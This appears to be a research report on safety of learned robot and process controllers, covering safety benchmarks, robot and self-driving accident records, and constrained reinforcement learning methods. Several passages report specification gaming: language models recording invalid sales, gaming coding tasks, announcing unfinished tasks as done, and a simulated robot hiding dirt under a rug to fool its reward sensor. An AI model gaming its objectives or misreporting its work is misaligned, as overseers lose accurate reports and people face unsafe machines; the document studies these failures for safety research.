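Vision-language-action models usually provide no written reasoning to check, so researchers examine their movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores recorded runs for safety separately from success, because a robot can deliver a crate and still hit a shelf on the way. It takes its limits from sources such as safety standards and hardware specifications, and a run counts as safe only if it meets every limit that applies to the task. It would need extra signals to measure closeness to people, heat damage and actual spills, so its scores miss some of the hazards that matter most in a warehouse. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) instead builds 66 basic scenarios around hazards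 and varies the scene, the wording and the camera image separately, which helps locate the cause of a failure.

According to Parada, Google DeepMind's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a planner refuses unsafe function calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The crate robot in the examples above lacked much the same abilities. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near, restarted it once the area was clear, and beat its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions.

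Google DeepMind ran these evaluations itself, and its conditions of use are more cautious. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version's ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A warehouse would therefore still need conventional protection around the robot.

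### Does understanding the request prevent gaming?

There are good reasons to expect language models to game their objectives less than controllers trained on a reward formula. The robot arm flipped a Lego brick because its reward didn't specify which way up the brick should be. A language model is trained on enough text about stacking that its instructions wouldn't need to specify this. A language model also usually considers only a few plans, while the cooling controller compared up to 100,000 actions at each step, so the language model is less likely to find an obscure loophole.

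Engineers can also correct a language model with plain-language instructions. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of gaming in the empty-file setting fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7 per cent. Telling models not to record invalid sales almost eliminated the practice. Changing the behaviour of an ordinary RL policy usually requires a new reward and more training.

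But those instructions named the exact trick, which engineers seldom know in advance. The instructions also worked less well in the programming tasks. Higher reasoning effort was associated with slightly more gaming overall, which is hard to explain if gaming is only a failure to understand the request. Dharna and colleagues also argue that large models trained on internet data have not removed the problem and can make it worse.

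Language models also add errors that a cooling controller can't make, such as misreading a request or announcing that a task is finished when it isn't. When Berman and colleagues put a language model in charge of a vision-language-action model, the pair did worse than the action model alone. With older language models, the pair lost most of the action model's performance. The best recent ones preserved most of it and helped with tasks the action model could not do by itself. This suggests that adding a language model does less harm than it used to, and that it may already be worthwhile for hard tasks.

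For machinery, the added errors currently look like the more serious problem. Understanding a request helps when someone can describe the danger in a sentence, but many of the failures above came from not looking at the scene or losing track of it. For example, GPT-6 Astra wiped the memory module with a wet tissue, although it could almost certainly explain why that is bad for electronics.

A fairer comparison would give a language model and an RL policy the same machine and the same flawed target, but none of these studies does that. The invented building with no meter on its fans would be a good first test. An RL policy rewarded for low chiller power would raise the water temperature to 9 °C, while a language model might ask how much electricity the fans use.

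## Which accidents are on record, and what caused them?

Industrial robots killed people long before any of them used AI. The first such death in the US was in 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan, where an automated transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams as he climbed a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, explains that most industrial robots carry out the movements programmed into them, whatever is in the way. The accident would have looked the same to a witness if a learned policy had chosen the movement, so finding the cause takes an investigation.

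An accident can result from a wrong objective or distribution shift in a learned controller, a faulty fixed program or setting, a missing guard, a broken part, or a person being inside a restricted area when the machine moves. One accident can have several of these causes.

### What the official counts contain

US injury statistics have no separate code for robots. For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the written descriptions in the national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit the person. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots, and 34 of the 41 were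 fixed in place. Layne believes the true number of deaths is higher, because the search missed any description that didn't contain one of the search terms.

Injuries are more common. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mostly cutting off fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking bones in the legs and feet.

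The largest set of cases comes from Ohio's state insurance scheme for injured workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. In 85 per cent of them, the worker missed a week of work or less. The yearly number of claims fell by about half over the period. Many claims had nothing to do with how a robot behaved. About a fifth were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting robot parts, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. Neither this study nor Layne's distinguishes robots that used AI from those that did not.

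### People inside the machine's space

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, an enclosed area where robots operate, to adjust a sensor. The worker then asked the operator to restart the equipment and watched its three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's space. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot accidents, gives this account and cites only an OSHA record. Robots that repeat a cycle probably follow a fixed program, but the entry doesn't describe their software, so it is unknown whether they used AI.

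Two years earlier, at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, 20-year-old Regina Allen Elsea entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line stopped. The robot restarted and crushed her. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports that OSHA found the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance.

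In September 2026, a machine that stacks products on pallets developed a fault during a test at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. Staff stopped it, dealt with the fault and told everyone to leave the area. They then restarted it without noticing that a contractor in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. He died four days later. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (Seol, 2026), a Korean news report, mentions no role for AI, and the police and the labour ministry were still investigating when it was published.

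Other entries in the register are similar. In *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker entered a machine in February 2019 to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door from inside, which probably allowed the machine to run. In *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*, a machine operator at a cheese factory in 2024 may have gone into the machine to straighten a crooked box. In all these accounts, the machine's movement would have been routine if nobody had been there. For traditional robots, Layne advises shutting off the power completely and locking it off before non-routine work, which would also protect people from a learned controller.

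A warehouse death in Washington State is closer to a case of wrong objectives. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, a water bottling company used driverless forklifts that stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. Loose strips of plastic wrap often set off the alarm. In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator probably bent down under a forklift's raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered, to pull a strip away. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reports that nobody had put the forklift into emergency stop, so it reset once the plastic was gone and lowered its forks onto him.

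The program treated a clear sensor field as a sign of safety, but the field did not cover the space under the forks. This was not specification gaming, because nothing suggests that the vehicle had learned this rule or gained anything by exploiting it.

### A software change and an emergency stop that failed

On 24 May 2019, an employee was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless machine that carries loads. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she stood, but someone had since marked it as "free", and the vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there, pinning her against another pallet. A coworker pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. She dislocated and fractured her hip, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*.

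This accident is best classified as a faulty fixed program combined with a failed part. The vehicle was working somewhere it had not worked before, but this was not distribution shift, because the vehicle did not misjudge unfamiliar surroundings. It used the area as the new setting allowed, and the setting was wrong. The account leaves out who changed the setting, whether anyone checked the change and why the stop button didn't work. It also leaves out what kind of software planned the vehicle's movements, so it is unknown whether the vehicle used AI.

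Accident records can contain little detail, as two accidents from 2021 show. *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture* reports that the loading station had no light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when a hand breaks them. *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* describes a worker who was servicing one guided vehicle when a second drove up and hit him with its forks, but it gives no cause. The second vehicle may have failed to detect him, or it may have had no sensor facing that way.

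### A warehouse fire and a packing plant

In July 2021, three robots collided at a warehouse in south-east London belonging to Ocado, an online grocer, and started a fire that drew international attention. Central software directs these robots as they run along a grid above stacks of storage bins. An error in that software could make them collide, but so could a lost radio signal or a jammed wheel. Ocado announced the collision but didn't explain it, so its cause and any role AI played are unknown.

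In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea crushed a robotics company employee who was checking its sensor. Early press reports suggested that the robot had mistaken the man for a box of peppers, but they did not establish that it used a learned vision model. If it did, the accident would be a plausible case of distribution shift. A simple sensor that triggers the arm whenever something is on the conveyor, without classifying it, would have had the same result.

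### Humanoids at tests and shows

Accidents with humanoid robots are more likely to involve failures of learned control, because developers often train the robots' balance and movement in simulation. In May 2025 a Unitree H1, a humanoid made in China, thrashed about during a test, knocking over the computer that controlled it, until someone cut the power. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the movements to badly tuned algorithms for rebalancing the robot. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents and summarises them with AI.

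The same monitor contains *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), apparently a second entry for the same event, so counting entries would count it twice. The entry describes a "rogue" robot, attached to a crane and "attempting to free itself", but a balancing program has no such motive. The crane may explain the behavior. A policy trained to balance a robot with its feet on the floor could make it move wildly when it hangs in the air, because its leg movements no longer have the expected effect. That would be distribution shift, but confirming it would require the robot's training history and logs.

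Later cases are similarly unclear:

- In December 2025 a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicked an engineer while testing software that imitates human movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classes this as a malfunction, but if the robot was copying a person's kick, it may have done exactly what it was built to do.
- A humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).
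- In June 2026 a humanoid performing martial arts in Xinjiang reportedly kicked a boy in the abdomen, without serious harm. The AI Incident Database notes that there were no clear barriers between the robot and the children. That points to a missing guard, since a kick was part of the show.
- In August 2026 several humanoids lost control, hit barriers or broke at the waist before two robotics events in Beijing. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) reports only damage to property.

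None of these happened in ordinary factory production. Lawsuits contain claims about humanoids closer to the workplace, but a complaint gives only one side's account. In November 2025, a former safety engineer sued the US company Figure AI, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He also alleged that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door. The company said it had fired him for poor performance. Even if a court accepted his account of the door, the cause of the robot's movement would still be unknown.

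### Two road crashes with much fuller records

Investigators have examined two self-driving car crashes in far more detail than any robot accident above. Cars are not industrial machinery, but self-driving ones are heavy machines with learned perception.

The first was in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car developed by Uber was driving itself at 45 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat, when Elaine Herzberg walked a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigators. At 45 miles an hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

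The software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It changed its classification several times, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the investigators' findings. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking needed was more than the system could use. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

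The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The perception software failed first, but the investigators expected a prototype to have limitations, so they concentrated on what should have protected people when it failed.

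The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi then began to pull over. The woman was still pinned underneath, and the taxi dragged her 20 feet, about six metres (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

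Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. Up to the first collision, the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors: the taxi failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her and was wrong about its own location. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise warned that a car might pull over instead of staying still after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

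Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a safe state after a minor collision, but here the software did so because it had misidentified what happened. The case is relevant to factories because restarting a machine or returning it to its home position can be equally harmful if somebody is trapped.

The Cruise evidence is less independent than the Tempe report, because Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that produced the main Cruise report, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024). Later analyses by outsiders such as Koopman (2024) draw on the same commissioned documents, so they don't confirm the facts independently. The technical findings are still fairly credible, because they describe serious faults in the client's own product.

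### How many were alignment failures?

The table gives the cause that the evidence best supports for the main cases.

| Accident | Best-supported cause | AI in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Person under the forks; automatic reset | Unknown |
| Ajin USA, 2016 | Person inside; no procedure to prevent start-up | Unknown |
| Robot cell, 2018 | Person inside | Unknown |
| Guided vehicle, 2019 | Wrong software setting; failed emergency stop | Unknown |
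| Weld station, 2021 | Missing guard | Unknown |
| Ocado fire, 2021 | Robots collided, reason unknown | Unknown |
| Packing plant, 2023 | Person within reach; sensing error possible | Unknown |
| Unitree H1, 2025 | Balancing software, according to press reports | Yes, extent unknown |
| Pallet machine, 2026 | Person inside at restart; investigation open | Unknown |
| Uber, 2018 | Inattentive operator; perception failure; weak safeguards | Learned perception |
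| Cruise, 2023 | Wrong classification of the collision | Learned perception; role in this error unknown |

None of the industrial accidents has been shown to be an alignment failure, in the sense of a wrong objective or distribution shift in a learned controller. The H1 case may have involved distribution shift. The Uber crash is a stronger candidate, because a training set might include too few examples of a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road at night. However, the NTSB's findings concern the system's limitations, not the contents of its training data. No accident in the table has been shown to involve reward hacking.

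### Are such failures rare, or do the records miss them?

AI failures are scarce in the older records largely because AI was rare in industrial robots. Layne's count ends in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the OSHA injury reports in 2022, when most industrial robots still followed fixed programs and so couldn't learn to game a reward. Most of the known deaths can also be fully explained without a software fault. If someone restarted a robot with a person inside its work area, better data on its program would not change that explanation.

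The number of learned robots is also still small. *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) puts worldwide humanoid installations at about 16,000 in 2025, whereas Layne cites about 400,000 industrial robots installed in 2017 alone. US records contain fewer than two robot deaths a year from a large population of conventional machines. A few thousand learned robots would probably cause no deaths in a typical year even if each were several times as dangerous as a conventional one. The risk per machine may be low, but the low count doesn't establish that.

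The records would also not show most alignment failures if they did occur. Suppose the guided vehicle in the 2019 accident had run a learned policy, and entered the area because its reward counted only the pallets it delivered. The accident summary, which describes an employee, a pallet and a broken hip, could still read exactly the same. An investigator needs to know the reward to identify reward hacking, and needs to compare the conditions at the time with those in training to identify distribution shift.

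Workplace records often lack even basic facts. Each Ohio claim includes a description of one to three sentences. In 55 per cent of cases, Suresh and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether it had power. Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed descriptions in OSHA's reports.

The relevant records are hard to find. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under the keyword "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. The list includes a death from natural causes but omits all five of the Machine Record accidents described above that happened in that period, including one in which a robotic arm injured a worker. It gives each accident's date, industry and a short title, and marks the fatal ones, but has no column for software or AI.

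Companies control much of the remaining evidence. In its early contacts with some regulators, Cruise reported that its car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out that it had then moved again and dragged her, according to documents that Fortune cites. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said one reason was the company's failure to disclose this second movement. Cruise then commissioned the outside reviews. Without video of the second movement, the software would have appeared to stop correctly.

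Investigators lower the count further when they record only one cause per accident. In an official table of this kind, the Tempe crash would be listed under "distracted operator", although the software had failed for more than five seconds to recognise a pedestrian. A factory report that gives only "employee entered cell" could leave out a learned controller's error in the same way.

The two road crashes support the second explanation, because detailed investigations found failures of automated perception or judgment in both. This support is limited, since investigators looked closely at these cars because they were automated, and both cases were chosen here for their detailed records. Together with the dates of the official counts, the evidence suggests that alignment failures were actually rare in the older accidents, but current records are too poor to show whether they still are.

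A few additions would make accident records more useful. An article for the World Economic Forum (2022) argues that investigators need to know which information a robot acted on, particularly when it has harmed someone. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. The model number isn't enough for a learned controller, because two identical arms can run different policies and an update can change either one. Investigators would also need the software version, the objective, and a log of the controller's observations and actions before the accident. The NTSB could determine when Uber's car first detected Herzberg to a tenth of a second because the car had kept such a log.

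## Can a controller be trained to stay within safe limits?

The plants described earlier restrict their learned controllers from outside, by checking each action and shutting down the process if a reading goes too far. A controller can also learn about the limits during training, so that it plans ahead to avoid breaking them. The usual first attempt is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated huge penalties for leaving the zone. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

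### A reward and a separate limit

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem: its states, actions and reward, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, called the cost, and a limit d:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The cost here measures danger. For a chemical reactor, it could be 1 for every minute above 80 °C, with the limit d set at one minute a day. The engineers then have to decide how much time above 80 °C the reactor can tolerate, which is easier than deciding how much extra product would justify a minute of overheating.

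### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets training find its size. It combines both scores into one:

combined score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

An imaginary opponent chooses the multiplier λ (lambda), which can't be negative, to make the combined score as low as possible. If a policy's cost is above d, the opponent can lower the score without bound by raising λ. If the cost is at or below d, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy with the best score against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward while keeping its cost at or below d.

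In practice, the software alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and moving λ in the direction that lowers the combined score:

new λ = old λ + step size × (cost − d), or zero if the result is negative

So λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is slack. Suppose that, for a given λ, the reactor's best policy spends 6 − λ minutes a day above 80 °C, or none if λ is 6 or more. With a step size of 1.5 and a limit of one minute, training goes like this:

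| Round | λ | Minutes above 80 °C | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| 6 | 4.875 | 1.125 | +0.19 |

λ settles at 5 and the time above 80 °C settles at one minute a day, but the policy breaks the limit in three of the first six rounds. A step size of 0.1 would remove the swings, but the policy would then break the limit in every round, and after ten updates it would still spend 2.7 minutes a day above 80 °C.

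The swings occur because the multiplier adds up past violations, as the integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors, and it overshoots in the same way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added proportional and derivative terms to the update, which damped the swings in simulated robot tasks. The new terms need tuning too. According to the documentation of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of safety benchmarks, the multiplier oscillates if the proportional term is too strong.

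Starting with a high λ is more cautious, but Achiam and colleagues found that it can greatly reduce reward. It also may not keep the policy safe for long, because once λ has come down, the policy can learn a new, more dangerous behaviour faster than λ can rise again. In one of their experiments, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and exceeded the limit.

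### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy produced during training to stay within the limit, not only the final one. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of adjusting the old one. It aims to select the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and that differ from the current policy by no more than a small amount, δ. The change must be small because the estimates come from situations that the current policy reached, and a very different policy would reach others.

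Achiam and colleagues first prove that a stricter version, which charges heavily for any change to the policy, never breaks the limit if it starts within it. That version learns too slowly to be practical. For the version with a cap of δ, they prove only that

cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less, and ε is the most that one step under the new policy can change the expected future cost, in any state. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the cost can exceed the limit by up to 140 under the formula. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted total cost of only 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy with these values.

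In practice, the algorithm enforces the limit even more loosely, because it treats the cost as a straight line near the current policy and estimates it from a limited number of runs. If an update exceeds the limit and no nearby policy can meet it, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. To leave some margin, the team also added the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost.

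CPO did much better in experiments than in its theoretical worst case. It approximately enforced the limit in all five combinations of simulated robot and task, more consistently than the Lagrangian method. In the simplest tasks, it settled almost exactly at the limit. This is the best result when breaking the limit would earn more reward, but it leaves no margin for a sensor that reads low or a simulator that is slightly wrong.

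### Ninety-nine perfect days

Even a perfect solution to the constrained problem guarantees only that the average stays within the limit. Suppose one policy overheats the reactor for one minute every day, and another has 99 perfect days followed by a day with 100 minutes in a row above 80 °C. Both meet the limit because both average one minute a day, but the reactor may survive one minute of overheating and not 100.

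Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety, in contrast to hard safety, which requires the limit to hold at every step. They write that process plants typically need hard safety during and after training, whereas standard constrained methods mainly provide statistical safety after training.

A chance constraint limits how often violations may happen. For a process that runs in batches, it could be

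probability that every limit holds throughout the batch ≥ 99 per cent

Requiring a 99 per cent chance of staying within limits throughout a batch is much stricter than requiring a 99 per cent chance at each step. If a batch has 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation, only 37 per cent of batches will have none. *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated process-control problems, uses the probability of at least one violation across all steps as a key measure of performance.

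*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) applied a chance constraint, which caps the probability of breaking a limit, to a simulated bioreactor in which microbes produce a pigment. The paper notes that satisfying limits only on average means, "roughly speaking", violating them half the time. This makes sense for a fluctuating quantity such as a concentration, because if its average is at the limit, about half of its values will be above it.

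The researchers trained the policy with tighter limits than the real ones. They simulated 1,000 batches to see how much the concentrations varied, set safety margins accordingly, retrained the policy and repeated these steps until the batches met the 99 per cent target. Without margins, the violation rate was almost 50 per cent. The margins reduced the final product concentration from 0.167 to 0.163, or about 2 per cent, which is a small loss for so much extra safety. But the result depends on the simulator, which the team varied by assuming 10 per cent uncertainty in several of its parameters.

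A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its severity. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. The table compares the two reactor policies with a third, which has one bad day with a ten-hour violation.

| | One minute every day | One day of 100 minutes | One day of 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 1 | 1 | 6 |
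| Days with more than ten minutes | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of days (CVaR) | 1 | 20 | 120 |

A rule that 99 per cent of days must stay within ten minutes would allow all three policies, while a CVaR limit of five minutes would allow only the first. Bloor and colleagues review studies of stock control in which a CVaR constraint greatly reduced the worst losses, often with only a small drop in average profit.

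Both measures depend on rare events, so they need a lot of data. In 200 simulated days, the worst 1 per cent is only two days. If the simulator can't reproduce whatever causes the worst days in the real plant, such as a blocked coolant pipe, neither measure will account for it.

### Exploring from a safe starting point

The Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only after the policy has broken the limit. That does no harm in a simulator, but a policy that learns on a working reactor has to find better actions without first trying dangerous ones. This problem is called safe exploration, and most solutions start with a controller that already works.

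*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (Braniff and Tian, 2025) presents a neural network whose output initially matches that of a model predictive controller exactly. Extra layers in the network output zero at first and change only as it learns from the process. On a simulated reactor with safety limits, this approach far outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that started from scratch. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) keeps the conventional controller running and trains a policy to add corrections to its output, mainly in abnormal situations.

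The controller can then try a wider range of actions, but only where a model of the plant is confident about the result. Suppose operators have never opened the water tank's valve beyond 50 per cent, and the level has to stay below 2.8 metres. As in the Trane trials, the forecast (here, of the highest level) plus a margin for the model's uncertainty has to stay within the limit:

| Valve opening | Forecast | Margin | Total | Permitted? |
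|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 m | 0.1 m | 2.4 m | Yes |
| 55% | 2.4 m | 0.2 m | 2.6 m | Yes |
| 65% | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 3.0 m | Not yet |

The controller can safely try 55 per cent. If the new data reduce the margin at 65 per cent to 0.2 metres, the total there falls to 2.7 metres and the controller can try that opening too. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Mowbray and others that applies the idea during training. The margins are larger where the model is less certain, and the controller is penalised for relying on the model's uncertain predictions.

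This kind of exploration can miss a good setting if the settings next to it look too risky to try. It can also go wrong if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, for example because a sensor has drifted. And an action that looks safe now may leave no safe action for later. If the water is at 2.7 metres and rising fast, a slow valve may not close in time. *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (2023) avoids this last problem by training with a known set of states from which some action can always keep the plant within the set. But that set is hard to calculate for most nonlinear processes, which include most chemical plants.

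### Results in simulation

Researchers often test these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. According to Abbas and colleagues, earlier RL controllers struggled to match conventional ones on it. They report that their combination of RL and conventional control outperformed both the conventional controller and other RL methods.

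*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper machine, with added faults such as noisy sensors and sticking valves. It measured the share of deployed controllers that turned out to be unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe when deployed |
|---|---|
| PPO, a standard RL algorithm without constraints | 29.4% |
| Conventional PID control | 22.3% |
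| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 14.2% |
| CPO | 12.8% |
| Model predictive control designed to tolerate model errors | 11.2% |

Adding constraints to reinforcement learning cut the share of unsafe controllers by more than half, but roughly one in eight was still unsafe. A conventional method did at least as well as constrained policy optimization (CPO). It was also more cautious, leading to a definite decision in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent for CPO.

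### Results on real equipment

Tests on hardware are much rarer. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses one on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The policy decided when to run two gas-fired generators and a boiler, and when to store heat. Training penalised it for letting the water get too cold. A fixed rule also kept each generator on for at least three hours, and the old rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature left its permitted range.

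| | Rule-based, simulated | RL, simulated | Rule-based, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in water temperature | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Operating cost per kWh | 8.8 cents | 7.2 cents | 8.3 cents | 8.6 cents |

The policy did better than the rule-based controller on both measures over 90 simulated days, but worse on both over three days on the real network. Its developers had calibrated the simulator with data from that network, and the simulator's gas and electricity totals were within about 6 per cent of the measured values. The real test was short, and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the temperature shortfall was almost four times as large as in simulation, so a margin chosen in the simulator would probably have been too small.

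Bloor and colleagues describe two more successful cases. Gil and others trained a policy to imitate a PID controller that regulated acidity in open tanks of algae, then fine-tuned it every day on the real tanks. The fine-tuned policy followed its target more closely with less control effort. Park and others trained a policy on operating records from an industrial distillation column, then fine-tuned it on the column itself. Both policies started from the behaviour of an existing controller or operators, which supports beginning with something known to work. Neither case is evidence for the Lagrangian method or CPO.

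### Why do few methods reach working plants?

Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) find in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* that most applications of reinforcement learning (RL) have run only in simulation. Researchers give different reasons. Bloor and colleagues suspect that RL needs too much data, and add that it still lacks the explicit guarantees that safety-critical plants require. Braniff and Tian blame distrust of exploration and the difficulty of understanding what a policy has learned. Jang and colleagues argue that the obstacle is the lack of a sound way for plants to decide whether a finished policy is safe to use, rather than performance.

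Lademann and colleagues also describe some practical problems. An accurate simulator takes a lot of work to build, and manufacturers often don't reveal how their equipment's internal controls work. When the plant changes, engineers may have to update the simulator and retrain the policy. Operators may also distrust a policy that behaves strangely, as the one in Darmstadt did when it left one of the two generators off the whole time and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging.

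These explanations can all be true, and they all make it harder to justify replacing a controller that already works. One way to address the trust problem is to use RL to improve something operators can read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) does this with the operating recipe for a simulated polymer reactor.

### Do constraints cure reward hacking?

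If a policy finds a trick that earns reward without doing the job, engineers can add a constraint that forbids the trick. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot's reward came from a sensor that counted squares without visible dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Trained on this reward alone, it covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing to the bin.

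Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end. Under the new policy, the robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. In this small world, the penalty always equals the sensor's count of cleaned squares minus the number of patches delivered, so it measures exactly how much the robot inflates the count.

Osei states that the new policy no longer abandons dirt, but the paper's figures show a remaining cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been holding undelivered dirt when time ran out. The constraint can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Osei also trained the second robot for longer and gave it demonstrations of cleaning without cheating. The cost was exact only because Osei already knew every way the robot could cheat.

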